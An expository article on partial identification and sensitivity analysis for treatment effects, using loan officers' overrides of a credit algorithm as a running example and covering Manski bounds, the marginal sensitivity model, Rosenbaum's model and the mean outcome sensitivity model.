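*Bounding Disagreements About Treatment Effects* (Manski and Nagin, 1998) showed how strongly a conclusion can depend on such assumptions. The paper examined whether sending young offenders to residential facilities makes them more likely to reoffend. The judges' decisions raise the same problem as a doctor's choice between two treatments, although no algorithm was involved.

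According to Tabarrok's lecture notes on the study, *Manski Bounds* (2008), the data covered 13,197 juveniles in Utah between 1970 and 1974. Judges sent 11% of them to residential facilities, and 77% of this group reoffended within two years, against 59% of the rest. Taken at face value, these figures mean that confinement raised reoffending by 18 percentage points. With no assumption about how judges chose, the effect could be anything from a fall of 56 points to a rise of 44.

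Manski and Nagin then tried two models of how judges decide. In the "skimming" model, judges send the higher-risk offenders to residential facilities. In the "outcome optimization" model, they choose whichever sentence makes reoffending less likely. The table shows the effect of residential treatment on reoffending, in percentage points, by the offender's number of prior referrals to juvenile court.

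| Earlier referrals | Raw difference | No assumption | Skimming | Outcome optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (7,406) | +9 | −48 to +52 | −48 to +9 | −2 to +50 |
| One (2,719) | +7 | −65 to +35 | −65 to +7 | −3 to +26 |
| Two or more (3,072) | +2 | −65 to +35 | −65 to +2 | −4 to +13 |

The skimming assumption, that judges confine the offenders most likely to reoffend, works like the assumption that refused applicants are riskier. If it holds, the raw difference in reoffending overstates the harm of confinement, so that difference is an upper bound. Under outcome optimization, confinement could reduce reoffending by at most a few points but could increase it by a lot.

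The two models' estimates differed more when Manski and Nagin also assumed that offenders in different court districts respond alike to the same sentence. For offenders with one earlier referral, the skimming model then implied that confinement reduced reoffending by 8 to 59 points, while the outcome optimization model implied that it increased reoffending by 7 to 19 points. Both models used the same records, and Tabarrok remarks that the conclusions follow much more from the assumptions about judges than from the data.

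Outcome optimization would be a poor assumption for valuing overrides, because it comes close to assuming what the lender is trying to find out, which is how well officers choose. If an officer refuses applicants only when they are more likely than not to fail, then b ≥ 200 and V ≥ +180.

### Is such a wide interval worth having?

Two analysts who make different strong assumptions can argue about the same log indefinitely. Manski recommends starting from the data alone partly for this reason. If the analysts first work out what follows without those assumptions, they can agree on that much and see which assumption divides them. In the lecture *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, Manski (2006) describes this as building "a domain of consensus". The more an analyst assumes, the less reason others have to believe the conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing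 Credibility. He blames research incentives for much of the reliance on strong assumptions, since both colleagues and the public reward firm answers.

An obvious objection is that an interval running from clear harm to clear benefit doesn't help anyone decide. Mendez (2026), in *Partial Identification*, gives an example with 1,000 simulated workers, some of whom took a training course. The course raised their chance of finding a job by 27 percentage points, but the no-assumption interval ran from −30 to +70 points. *Introduction to Partial Identification*, a tutorial on the same example, calls these bounds "useless for policy".

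In the 2006 lecture, Manski treats the data alone as a starting point, to which analysts add assumptions of increasing strength. He also accepts that empirical evidence alone can never show that one treatment is better than another. In *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty* (2025), he uses decision theory to choose between policies whose bounds overlap.

For overrides, the reply is strongest where each action has its own outcome, because the interval then always includes zero. It is weaker under selective labels, where a lender whose officers seldom refuse loans against advice may learn whether the overrides' value is positive or negative. The lender can also tell whether the exercise is worthwhile before any loan matures, because the interval's width depends only on the number of overrides that were refusals, which it already knows.

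An interval that includes zero can still settle some decisions. Suppose review costs $30 an application, or $300,000 in total, and each extra correct decision is worth $500. Overrides could then earn at most 580 × $500 = $290,000, so they can't pay for the review even if all 400 refusals were right. At $20 an application, review would cost $200,000, and the decision would depend on b. Review would cover its cost only if at least 310 of the 400 refused applicants would have failed, when similar approved applicants fail at 20%. That would take very well-informed officers, but the lender can't rule it out from the log alone. Ruling it out requires assuming some limit on how much the refused applicants differ from similar approved ones.

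## How does the marginal sensitivity model bound the hidden influence on decisions?

Loan officers who refuse applicants against advice probably know something that the log leaves out, but they can't foresee every default. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst expresses this judgement as a number by assuming a limit on how strongly hidden facts influence decisions. The analyst then works out the range of results that fits both the log and the limit, and loosens the limit to see when the conclusion fails.

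The idea comes from the dispute over whether smoking causes lung cancer. In 1958, Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between the two. A year later, Cornfield and colleagues calculated that, to explain the link, the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which seemed unlikely (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*).

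Zhiqiang Tan, a statistician, proposed the marginal sensitivity model in 2006. It limits how much a hidden fact can change the odds of a decision.

### Changing the odds of approval

The odds of approval are the probability of approval divided by the probability of refusal. Among the 7,000 applicants whom the algorithm would approve, officers approve 6,600 and refuse 400, so the odds are 16.5 to 1.

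Write e(x) for the propensity, the probability of approval for applicants with record x, and e(x, u) for the probability of approval when the hidden facts are u. The model assumes that, for some number Λ of at least 1 and for every x and u,

1/Λ ≤ [e(x, u) / (1 − e(x, u))] ÷ [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ≤ Λ

The marginal sensitivity model also assumes that the record and the hidden facts, u, together account for any link between decisions and outcomes. Dorn, Guo and Kallus (2021), in *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding*, call this assumption innocuous because u can include the potential outcomes themselves. The analyst doesn't have to say how many hidden facts there are or how they combine.

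If Λ = 1, hidden facts make no difference to the odds, and the matched estimate from earlier is correct. If Λ = 2, they can at most double or halve the odds. For simplicity, suppose the 7,000 applicants all have the same record. An applicant's odds of approval can then range from 8.25 to 33, so the chance of refusal lies between 2.9% and 10.8%, compared with an average of 5.7%. The same Λ allows a larger change in probability when decisions are more evenly split. If officers approved half of all applicants, Λ = 2 would allow chances of approval from 33% to 67%.

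### From decisions to outcomes

To calculate V, the lender needs a limit on how often refused applicants would have failed. The lender can derive this from the limit on decisions using Bayes' rule.

Let e(x, y) be the probability of approval for applicants with record x whose outcome, if approved, would be y. Officers don't see y, but they may see facts related to it, so e(x, y) is an average of e(x, u) over the hidden facts u of the applicants with that outcome. Since every e(x, u) lies within the limits set by Λ, their average does too.

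Bayes' rule then gives

P(Y(1) = y | D = 0, x) / P(Y(1) = y | D = 1, x) = [e(x) / (1 − e(x))] ÷ [e(x, y) / (1 − e(x, y))]

The right-hand side lies between 1/Λ and Λ, so each outcome is between 1/Λ and Λ times as common among refused applicants as among approved applicants with the same record.

Let m be the failure rate among approved applicants and r the unknown rate among refused ones. Applying the limit to failure and then to repayment gives

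1/Λ ≤ r/m ≤ Λ and 1/Λ ≤ (1 − r)/(1 − m) ≤ Λ

Solving both for r gives

max(m/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − m)) ≤ r ≤ min(Λm, 1 − (1 − m)/Λ)

Dorn and colleagues obtain the same formula for yes-or-no outcomes and show that the bounds are sharp. As Λ grows, the bounds approach Manski's no-assumption bounds. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) treats these cases as one family in which the analyst reweights the observed outcomes. Fixing the weights at 1 assumes no hidden influence, allowing any weight from 0 to infinity gives Manski's bounds, and the marginal sensitivity model lies in between.

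### The lender at each value of Λ

Approved applicants fail at a rate of m = 20%. At Λ = 2, the failure rate among refused applicants is therefore between 20%/2 = 10% and 2 × 20% = 40%. Of the 400 people refused against advice, between 40 and 160 would have failed, so V = 2b − 220 is between −140 and +100. The table repeats the calculation for other values of Λ.

| Λ | Failure rate among refused applicants | Value of overrides, V |
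|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | −60 |
| 1.375 | 14.5% to 27.5% | −104 to 0 |
| 2 | 10% to 40% | −140 to +100 |
| 3 | 6.7% to 60% | −167 to +260 |
| 5 | 4% to 84% | −188 to +452 |
| 10 | 2% to 92% | −204 to +516 |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | −220 to +580 |

The matched estimate suggests that overrides do harm, and this conclusion holds as long as Λ is below 1.375. This threshold is the conclusion's breakdown value, the smallest hidden influence at which it no longer follows from the data. *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies* (2025) calls the same quantity a sensitivity value. The lender can't conclude that overrides help at any value of Λ, because the lower end of the range starts at −60 and falls as Λ increases.

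A breakdown value of 1.375 is easier to judge in terms of how well officers choose whom to refuse. At that value, 110 of the 400 refused applicants would have failed, so officers would be refusing 7.7% of the applicants who would fail (110 of 1,430) and 5.2% of those who would repay (290 of 5,570). If officers can tell the two groups apart better than that, the overrides help. A later section covers the other evidence needed to decide how large Λ could realistically be.

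The limit can settle a decision even when it doesn't determine the sign of V. At $20 an application, the review described earlier covers its cost only if at least 310 of the 400 refused applicants would have failed, which requires a Λ of at least 3.875. A lender who is confident that hidden facts can't triple the odds can therefore conclude that the review wouldn't cover its cost.

The upper end of the interval moves much further than the lower end because failures are the less common outcome, so their rate can rise further than it can fall. The model also treats both directions of hidden influence alike, so at Λ = 2 it allows for officers who mostly turn away good borrowers. If the lender assumes, as before, that refused applicants are at least as risky as similar approved ones, the interval narrows to between −60 and +100.

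The model is more useful where each action has its own outcome, because the no-assumption interval then always includes zero. In the earlier medical example, doctors overrode the algorithm for 100 patients and 70 of them recovered. Suppose similar patients who received the recommended treatment recovered 60% of the time. At Λ = 2, between 30 and 80 of the 100 would have recovered on the recommended treatment, so the overrides led to between 10 fewer and 40 more recoveries. Without the model, the range was 30 fewer to 70 more. If Λ is below 1.33, the overrides must have helped.

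### Rosenbaum's comparison of two cases

Many published analyses report Γ (gamma) instead of Λ. Γ comes from a model that Paul Rosenbaum introduced in 1987 for matched studies, which compares two applicants with the same record and assumes that the odds of approval for one are at most Γ times the odds for the other. Λ limits how far the odds for one applicant can differ from the average for that record. In geometric terms, Γ limits the diameter of a set and Λ limits a radius (Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025, *Partial Identification of Causal Effects for Endogenous Continuous Treatments*).

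At Λ = 2, one applicant's odds may be half the average and another's double, so their odds can differ by a factor of four. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) shows that, in general, a limit of Λ in the marginal model implies a limit of Γ = Λ² in Rosenbaum's model, and a limit of Γ in Rosenbaum's model implies a limit of Λ = Γ in the marginal model.

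The two limits therefore give different answers when set to the same number. For a yes-or-no outcome, Rosenbaum's model keeps the odds of failure among refused applicants between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds among approved ones. With Γ = 2, the lender's refused applicants would fail between 11.1% and 33.3% of the time, and V would lie between −131 and +47. With Λ = 2, the upper end was +100. An analyst who uses a Γ from a published study as Λ will get a wider interval than necessary. Using a Λ as Γ is more dangerous, because the interval may be too narrow.

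Dorn and Guo (2021), in *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, found that when each action has its own outcome, the marginal model allows the worst case for one action and the best case for the other to hold at once. An analyst can therefore bound the two actions separately and subtract the bounds without making the interval too wide. The corresponding result for Rosenbaum's model required an extra symmetry assumption.

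### Estimating the bounds from a real log

Few real applicants have exactly matching records, so analysts usually use weighting. To estimate how often refused applicants would have failed, they give each approved applicant the weight (1 − e(x))/e(x), which is large for records that officers often refuse. They then divide the weighted number of failures by the total weight. This gives the failure rate of an approved group whose records resemble those of the refused group.

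Hidden influence could make each of these weights wrong by a factor between 1/Λ and Λ. To find the highest possible failure rate, Zhao and colleagues multiply the weight of every failed loan by Λ and that of every repaid loan by 1/Λ. For the lowest, they do the reverse. If the outcome is an amount, such as the money lost on each loan, every loss above some cut-off gets the high weight and every loss below it gets the low one. A computer can find the bound by trying each observed loss as the cut-off and keeping the most extreme result.

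Tan had already worked out how to compute such a range in 2006, but without allowing for sampling error. Zhao and colleagues add it with a percentile bootstrap:

1. Draw a new log of the same size by picking cases at random from the real log, with repeats allowed.
2. Estimate the propensities again from the new log.
3. Find the lowest and highest weighted averages that Λ allows.
4. Repeat many times. For a 95% interval, take the 2.5th percentile of the lowest values and the 97.5th percentile of the highest.

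The resulting interval reflects both the missing outcomes and the limited number of cases, and takes little more computing than an ordinary bootstrap. In simulations with 200 cases, intervals designed to be right 90% of the time were right that often when propensities were moderate, but less often when some propensities were close to zero, because a few cases then carried very large weights. The lender's overrides to refuse mostly avoid this problem because officers approve most similar applicants, so the average weight is small.

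### Why the first bounds were too wide

In the lender's case, this method would double the weight of failed loans at Λ = 2 and halve the weight of repaid ones. The weighted failure rate would be

(2 × 0.2) / (2 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8) = 50%

The sharp upper bound on the failure rate among refused applicants is 40%. Their probabilities of failing and repaying add up to 1, so the weights must average exactly 1 among applicants with the same record. If failed loans count double, repaid loans must therefore count 0.75 times, which gives 2 × 0.2 = 40%. If repaid loans counted only ½ times, the average weight would be 2 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.8, and dividing by it would raise the bound to 50%. Without the constraint, the upper end of V would be +180 at Λ = 2, and the lender could no longer conclude that V is negative once Λ reached 1.23, rather than 1.375.

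The bounds have even more slack when there are many different records. In an example from Dorn and Guo, half of the people with each record receive a treatment. At Λ = 2, Zhao and colleagues' method still allows the chance of treatment to be one third for people with low values of a recorded feature and two thirds for the others, even though the data show that it is one half in both groups.

Ruling out every such contradiction requires infinitely many constraints, because the reweighted cases must reproduce the average of every function of the record. Tan knew of these constraints in 2006 but considered it impractical to impose them all. Dorn and Guo proved that one constraint is enough. For the upper bound, the analyst estimates the Λ/(Λ + 1) quantile of the outcome for each record and requires the reweighted cases to reproduce that quantile's average. The lower bound uses the 1/(Λ + 1)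 quantile instead.

The requirement that weights average 1 determines the quantile. Suppose the outcome is the money lost on a loan, and Λ = 2. The worst case doubles the weight of the largest losses and halves the weight of the rest. The weights average 1 only if the largest third of losses get double weight, since ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × ½ = 1, so the cut-off is the two-thirds quantile. It has to be found separately for each record, because a loss that is large for a safe-looking applicant might be ordinary for a risky-looking one.

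How much the sharp bounds improve on the earlier ones depends on how well the record predicts the outcome. Dorn and Guo compared the two on an outcome equal to a recorded feature plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. At Λ = 2, the sharp bounds on the average outcome were −0.27 and +0.27, however much the recorded feature varied. The earlier bounds were at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the feature's standard deviation. With σ = 3, they would run from about −0.85 to +0.85 or further.

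The lender's calculation changes in the same way if applicants' records differ. Suppose the 400 refused applicants are split evenly between two kinds of record. Approved applicants with the first kind fail 10% of the time, and those with the second fail 30% of the time. At Λ = 3, the highest possible failure rates for the two refused groups are 30% and 76.7%, which average 53.3%. The upper end of V is then +207, compared with +260 when the analyst treats all the applicants as having the same record.

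The sharper method's intervals can be too narrow in small samples. In Dorn and Guo's simulations with 500 cases, intervals designed to contain the whole range 90% of the time did so 85.4% of the time when a linear model estimated the quantiles, even though that model was correct. With a random forest, the figure was 95.5%. The earlier method's intervals contained the range every time because they were much too wide.

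Dorn and Guo also tested both methods on data from 668 American craftsmen and labourers in 1978. Union members earned about 26% more than similar non-members (0.23 on a logarithmic scale), but this might be because unions attracted more skilled workers. At Λ = 2, the benefit of membership was still statistically significant under the sharper method, while the earlier method's confidence interval included zero.

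### Two chances of getting the bounds right

Dorn and Guo's statistical guarantees cover only outcomes measured on a continuous scale, so they do not apply to whether a loan defaults. Dorn and colleagues later developed an estimator that also works for yes-or-no outcomes. It combines a model of decisions, which estimates the propensity, with a model of outcomes, which estimates the failure rate among approved cases.

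For yes-or-no outcomes, the estimated bounds approach the sharp ones as the log grows if the outcome model is right. If only the decision model is right, the bounds may be too wide but still contain the true range. This protects the lender if one of the models fits badly, but not if the lender chooses too small a Λ. The estimator also works with machine learning models and doesn't need a bootstrap. In a simulation with 1,000 cases and a yes-or-no outcome, intervals meant to be right 95% of the time were right between 92.2% and 96.5% of the time, depending on Λ.

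Dorn and colleagues' main application shows how fragile a statistically clear result can be. In 1996, Connors and colleagues reported that critically ill patients were less likely to survive if doctors inserted a catheter into the right side of the heart. Dorn and colleagues analysed records of 5,735 such patients from five US hospital centres. Assuming no hidden influence, they estimated that catheterisation lowered 30-day survival by 5.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 7.8). The bounds from Zhao and colleagues' method first included zero at Λ = 1.17, and those from the sharper method at Λ = 1.23. After allowing for sampling error, the breakdown value was only 1.12. If doctors catheterised the patients who looked sickest, a sign of illness missing from the record would need to change the odds of catheterisation by only about a quarter to account for the whole estimate.

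### Extensions from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has adapted the model to decisions and outcomes that aren't a simple yes or no. Dalal and Tchetgen Tchetgen extend it to treatments that vary in amount, such as credit limits or bail. They let the allowed hidden influence depend on the two amounts being compared, because a single Λ for all amounts can make the interval unnecessarily wide. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) covers two decisions in sequence and limits the hidden influence on each separately. This would suit a lender that reviews the same borrower more than once. *Doubly valid and doubly sharp sensitivity analysis to unobserved confounding* (2026) extends Dorn and colleagues' estimator to the time until an event, when follow-up ends early for some cases. Lenders face this problem whenever they analyse loans that borrowers are still repaying.

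Park, Lu and Yang (2026), in *Sharp sensitivity bounds and maximin policy learning under violations of principal ignorability*, measure how much information an analyst loses by keeping only the average outcome. They study people who take up a treatment only if it is offered, and whose outcomes are mixed with other people's in the data. In one comparison, the outcome ranged from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.5, half of the observed group were people of this type, and Λ was 5. An analyst who knew only the average and the range could place these people's average outcome between 0.167 and 0.833. Using the full distribution of outcomes narrowed this interval by 36% to 69%, with the largest reduction when outcomes clustered around the middle. For a yes-or-no outcome, the average already determines the full distribution, so keeping individual outcomes would not narrow the interval. A lender that measures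 money lost would get narrower bounds by keeping the individual amounts.

An instrument, which is a variable that affects the decision and affects the outcome only through it, can narrow the interval further. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) combines the model with an instrument to study how Medicaid coverage affected emergency department use in a health insurance experiment in Oregon. The lender could use random assignment of applicants to strict and lenient officers as an instrument.

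### When a hidden fact settles the decision

Reviewers often treat a hidden fact as decisive. An officer who learns that an applicant forged a payslip will refuse the loan whatever else the file contains. The odds of approval are then zero, so their ratio to the average odds is also zero, and no finite Λ allows for that.

The model can still cover the overrides that an organisation most hopes to get from its reviewers if Λ is defined on the outcome. Zhao and colleagues define it this way, following a suggestion by the statistician James Robins. The limit then applies only to e(x, y), the chance of approval for people who would fail and for people who would repay. The bounds on the failure rate stay the same because their derivation uses no other limit.

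For example, suppose 300 of the 7,000 applicants have a hidden warning, and officers refuse all of them. If approved, 52% would fail. Officers also refuse 100 of the other 6,700 applicants, and in this group the failure rate if approved is 20% for both the refused and the approved. The log again contains 1,320 failures among 6,600 approved loans, but 176 of the 400 refused applicants (156 + 20), or 44%, would have failed if approved. That is 2.2 times the rate among approved applicants, so Λ = 2.2 is enough, even though no finite Λ would be enough if the analyst defined it on the warning.

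The two definitions also differ when the fact isn't decisive. In the phone-call example, officers approved 200 of the 500 applicants with a warning, so the odds of approval were 0.67, about 1/25 of the average of 16.5. An analyst who therefore set Λ = 24.75 would get a range for V of −214 to +554, hardly narrower than with no assumption. But 43.75% of the refused applicants would have failed, against 20% of the approved ones, so the outcome-based Λ is only 2.19. With that Λ, V ranges from −147 to its true value of +130.

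The outcome-based Λ is smaller because it depends both on how strongly officers react to the fact and on how well the fact predicts failure. In the example where officers refuse all 300 applicants who have a warning, Λ would be 1 if those applicants failed at the usual rate of 20%, and 4 if they were certain to fail.

This makes the outcome-based Λ harder to think about. An officer can say how often a forged payslip leads to refusal, but not how often they refuse people who would have failed. Dorn and colleagues define the model on hidden facts partly because thinking of particular facts may help an analyst choose Λ. A lender can also use particular facts to choose the outcome-based Λ. It can start from a fact its officers mention, estimate how common it is and how often it leads to default, and then calculate the failure rate among refused applicants as in the examples above.

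Another response, proposed in *Sensitivity analysis under the f-sensitivity models* (Jin, Ren and Zhou, 2022), is to limit the average hidden influence across cases instead of the maximum. The paper gives the example of a hidden trait that follows a bell curve and gradually raises the odds of treatment. A few people have extreme values of the trait, so no finite Λ defined on the trait is large enough, although it barely matters for most people. Limiting the average takes account of how rare a strong influence is, but the limit is harder to explain to a credit committee than "at most double the odds".

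Defining Λ on the outcome doesn't help if reviewers are nearly perfect. If every refused applicant would have failed and some approved ones repaid, Λ is infinite again. Λ is also infinite if refused applicants would sometimes have failed but approved applicants with the same record never do. The second case is easy to miss because the formula still gives a precise answer. With m = 0, both Λm and m/Λ are zero, so the estimated failure rate among refused applicants is zero for every finite Λ. Dorn and Guo note a general version of this: if the record and the treatment predict the outcome perfectly, the interval shrinks to a single point however large Λ is.

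That answer could be badly wrong for overrides. Suppose applicants with excellent credit histories default only if they are using a stolen identity, and officers catch every thief. All the approved loans with such records are repaid, so the model implies that the refused ones would have been repaid too, and every caught thief is counted as a mistaken refusal. The log would be exactly the same if the officers had turned away honest customers. The no-assumption bounds are safer for records like these, where approved loans never fail.

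## What if the assumption is placed on outcomes instead of decisions?

A credit manager works with default rates every day, and could probably say whether refused applicants might default 5 or 50 percentage points more often than similar approved ones. The same manager may have no idea whether hidden facts doubled or tripled the odds of a refusal. An analyst can base bounds on the manager's judgement about default rates without modelling how officers decide.

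Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) called this approach the mean outcome sensitivity model in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments under Unmeasured Confounding*. The paper later became *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, which Rambachan and colleagues revised in November 2025. Rambachan (2026) lists it as forthcoming in *The Review of Economics and Statistics*.

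### The gap between refused and approved applicants

The analyst limits the difference in failure rates between refused and approved applicants with the same record:

δ(x) = P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, X = x) − P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1, X = x)

The assumption is that δ(x) lies between lower and upper limits, both of which may depend on the record. If both limits are zero, the matched estimate is correct. If the limits are −m(x) and 1 − m(x), where m(x) is the failure rate among approved applicants, the failure rate among refused applicants can be anything from 0% to 100%, which gives Manski's no-assumption bounds.

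If the lender approved everyone with record x, their failure rate would be

m(x) + (1 − e(x))·δ(x)

The gap counts only in proportion to 1 − e(x), the share of applicants whom officers refuse.

For the 400 applicants refused against advice, m is 20%, so b = 80 + 400δ and

V = −60 + 800δ

Each percentage point of gap therefore adds eight correct decisions. The overrides help if the gap is above 7.5 points. It was 23.75 points for the officers who phoned employers and −7.25 points for those who distrusted newcomers. Only the average gap across the 400 matters, so a manager doesn't need to judge the gap separately for each kind of applicant.

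An analyst can also express the limits as multiples of the approved applicants' failure rate:

ρ₁·m(x) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0, X = x) ≤ ρ₂·m(x)

Rambachan and colleagues write these multiples as Γ, but Rosenbaum uses Γ to compare the odds of a decision. For the lender, the breakdown value is a multiple of 27.5/20 = 1.375.

The choice between percentage points and multiples is itself an assumption. A gap of 10 points means that refused applicants fail six times as often as approved ones if approved ones fail 2% of the time, but only 1.2 times as often if approved ones fail 50% of the time. Multiples also share a weakness of the marginal sensitivity model that a limit in percentage points avoids. If approved loans never fail, any multiple of their failure rate is also zero, so the lender whose officers catch every identity thief would again count each catch as a mistake.

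### Which judgement is easier to make?

Rambachan and colleagues prefer to place the assumption on outcomes because it is hard to say how much unrecorded facts swayed the judges, doctors and managers who made the past decisions. People who build risk models already think about how much risk varies.

Analysts also made rough versions of this assumption long before the paper. Credit analysts often scale up the default rate of accepted applicants to guess the rate among rejected ones. In a 2018 study of bail, Kleinberg and colleagues recalculated their results under different assumptions about how often jailed defendants would have missed court. Bounding functions turn such guesses into a range that can vary with the information recorded about each case.

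A manager who knows default rates still doesn't know how large the gap is, though, because those rates come from approved loans and nobody has seen whether the refused applicants would repay. A lender that can interview its officers about what they look for may find it easier to make an assumption about their decisions. An assumption about the outcome gap suits cases where there is nobody to interview, such as when outcomes are missing because applicants turned down the bank's offer.

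The two approaches are closely related. The previous section derived the range of failure rates that Λ allows among refused applicants, and subtracting m from both ends gives the gap:

max(m/Λ, 1 − Λ(1 − m)) − m ≤ δ ≤ min(Λm, 1 − (1 − m)/Λ) − m

At Λ = 2, the lender's gap lies between −10 and +20 points. For records where approved applicants fail 2% of the time, the gap lies between −1 and +2 points, and for records where they fail 60% of the time, it lies between −30 and +20 points.

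A limit of Λ therefore always implies multiples between 1/Λ and Λ, but the reverse doesn't hold. If 60% of approved applicants fail, a multiple of 2 allows a failure rate of 100% among refused applicants, while Λ = 2 caps that rate at 80%. Rambachan and colleagues note that Rosenbaum's model also implies bounds of this kind, so analysts who start from assumptions about decisions can use their estimators too.

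### From the gap to error rates

The same limits bound an algorithm's performance. Suppose the lender assumes that refused applicants fail at least as often as similar approved ones and at most twice as often. Then between 80 and 160 of the 400 applicants refused against the algorithm's advice would have failed. Approved applicants whom the algorithm recommended refusing failed 35% of the time, so c, the number who would have failed among the 2,400 whom both sides turned down, is between 840 and 1,680.

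| Measure of the algorithm | Assuming no gap | Refused fail 1 to 2 times as often |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations | 66.5% | 65.7% to 74.9% |
| True positive rate: share of would-be defaulters it recommends refusing | 42.9% | 41.5% to 57.4% |
| False positive rate: share of would-be repayers it recommends refusing | 25.8% | 16.5% to 26.1% |

The number of correct recommendations is 5,890 − b + c. The missing outcomes enter as a sum, so the lower bound uses the highest b and the lowest c, and the upper bound uses the reverse. The same method works for any measure that sums a contribution from each case, including mean squared error.

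The true positive rate is harder because the lender doesn't know how many would-be defaulters there are. The rate is

(210 + c) / (1,530 + b + c)

and c appears both above and below the line. With a yes-or-no recommendation the answer is still easy to find, since a larger c always raises this fraction and a larger b always lowers it. It is less obvious when the algorithm gives a score from 0 to 1 and the analyst wants the average score of would-be defaulters. Adding likely defaulters with a score of 0.4 raises the average if it is currently 0.35 and lowers it if it is 0.45. The best choice for each case depends on the average, which depends on the choices for all the other cases.

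Maximising or minimising a ratio of two linear expressions under linear limits is called a linear-fractional program. Rambachan and colleagues solve it with a method that Charnes and Cooper published in 1962. Let Uᵢ, between 0 and 1, describe where case i falls between its lowest and highest allowed failure rate. The problem is to maximise

(α·U + c₀) / (γ·U + d₀)

where α, γ, c₀ and d₀ come from the log and the assumed limits. Define a new variable W = 1/(γ·U + d₀) and replace each Uᵢ by Zᵢ = Uᵢ·W. The task is then to maximise α·Z + c₀W, subject to γ·Z + d₀W = 1 and 0 ≤ Zᵢ ≤ W. Every expression is now linear, and standard software can solve the problem for a very large log.

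### Expected welfare, and what overrides add

To calculate expected welfare, the analyst assigns a value to each of four results: a good loan, a bad loan, a correct refusal and a mistaken refusal. These values can vary with the record, for example by loan size. Expected welfare is a sum across cases, so its lower bound uses the highest allowed failure rate for approved applicants and the lowest for refused ones, and its upper bound uses the reverse.

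When a failure rate is known only within a range, the value assigned to refusals can change which decision has the better worst case. Suppose a group's failure rate lies between 30% and 60%, and the lender scores each correct decision +1 and each wrong one −1. Approving the group yields at least 1 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.2 per applicant, and refusing it yields at least 2 × 0.3 − 1 = −0.4, so approval has the better worst case. If the lender instead scores every refusal as zero, refusal has the better worst case. If the failure rate were known to be 45%, approval would score higher under both systems.

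Under the assumption in the table, V lies between −60 and +100 once the cases where the reviewers and the algorithm agree cancel out. Bounding each one's performance separately would again give a much wider range, from −900 to +940.

### Correcting the estimates

With real records, the analyst has to estimate both the propensity e(x) and the failure rate among approved applicants m(x), usually with machine learning. Errors in either model can distort the bounds. Rambachan and colleagues reduce this problem by fitting the models on one part of the log and correcting their predictions on another. For each case in the second part, they calculate

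m̂(x) + [D / ê(x)]·(Y − m̂(x))

where hats mark estimates. A refused applicant keeps the predicted failure rate. For an approved applicant, the formula adds the error in the prediction, with more weight if officers rarely approve such records. A similar correction applies to the term that contains the gap.

After these corrections, the remaining bias depends on the product of the two models' errors, so if each is off by about a tenth, the product is about a hundredth. Averaging the corrected values gives the bounds on accuracy or mean squared error. Ordinary confidence intervals are valid if both models' errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of cases. To bound an individual applicant's risk, the analyst regresses the corrected values on the recorded features. For true and false positive rates, the analyst divides the log into three parts, one to fit the models, one to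 estimate the limits on each case and one to solve the program.

In simulations with 5,000 cases and 500 recorded features, the corrected estimate of the upper bound on individual risk had an error 1.9% larger than that of an ideal method that knew the true propensities and failure rates. Without the correction and the splitting, the error was 18.4% larger. The estimated bounds on a true positive rate were close to the true values with as few as 500 cases.

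These corrections don't help if the assumed limits on the gap are wrong, because the gap can't be learned from the log and the corrections only address errors in what can.

### Personal loans at an Australian bank

Rambachan and colleagues applied the method to 372,346 personal loan applications at Commonwealth Bank of Australia between July 2017 and July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000 and the largest AU$50,000, and the bank offered a median interest rate of 14.9%. The record included income, occupation and credit history with the bank. The bank funded about a third of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months. These figures and the results below come from a 2024 version of the paper.

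The study examined how much the missing outcomes could change a credit score and the assessment of that score. It didn't measure the value of overrides. Some applications went unfunded because the applicant declined the bank's terms, so the hidden facts include some that no bank employee knew.

The researchers assumed that unfunded applicants were at least as likely to default as funded ones with the same record, and at most ρ₂ times as likely. They varied ρ₂. The lower limit rules out the possibility that the safest applicants went elsewhere, even though the researchers cite competing offers as a reason for hidden differences.

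They first built a robust score from the highest default risk that ρ₂ = 2 allows and compared it with an ordinary score trained on funded loans. Of the applicants in the fifth of ten risk groups under the ordinary score, 18.7% moved into the three safest or three riskiest groups under the robust score. If the bank funded only the safest third of applicants, switching scores would reverse the decision on 10.1% of all applications. The weights on occupation and recent late payments changed considerably, and the robust scores used the number of credit card applications, which the ordinary score did not.

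The researchers next tested a benchmark score, also trained on funded loans. Its mean squared error was 0.143 assuming no gap, and between 0.138 and 0.182 at ρ₂ = 2. The bounds were wider for its AUC, the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. The score's AUC was 0.637 assuming no gap, and between 0.575 and 0.705 at ρ₂ = 1.5.

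The squared errors are oddly high, since predicting no defaults when 2% of loans default gives a mean squared error of only 0.02. The researchers may have built or tested the score on a sample with many more defaults, so these figures are a poor guide to its errors on the bank's ordinary loans.

The main test concerned fairness. Assuming no gap, the score's mean squared error was 0.169 for applicants below the median income and 0.136 for those above it, or about 24% higher for the poorer group. The range of possible errors for each group widens as ρ₂ rises, and the two ranges first overlap at the breakdown value, ρ₂ = 1.69. Below this value, the score has a larger error for poorer applicants whatever the hidden facts are, but above it the difference might not exist.

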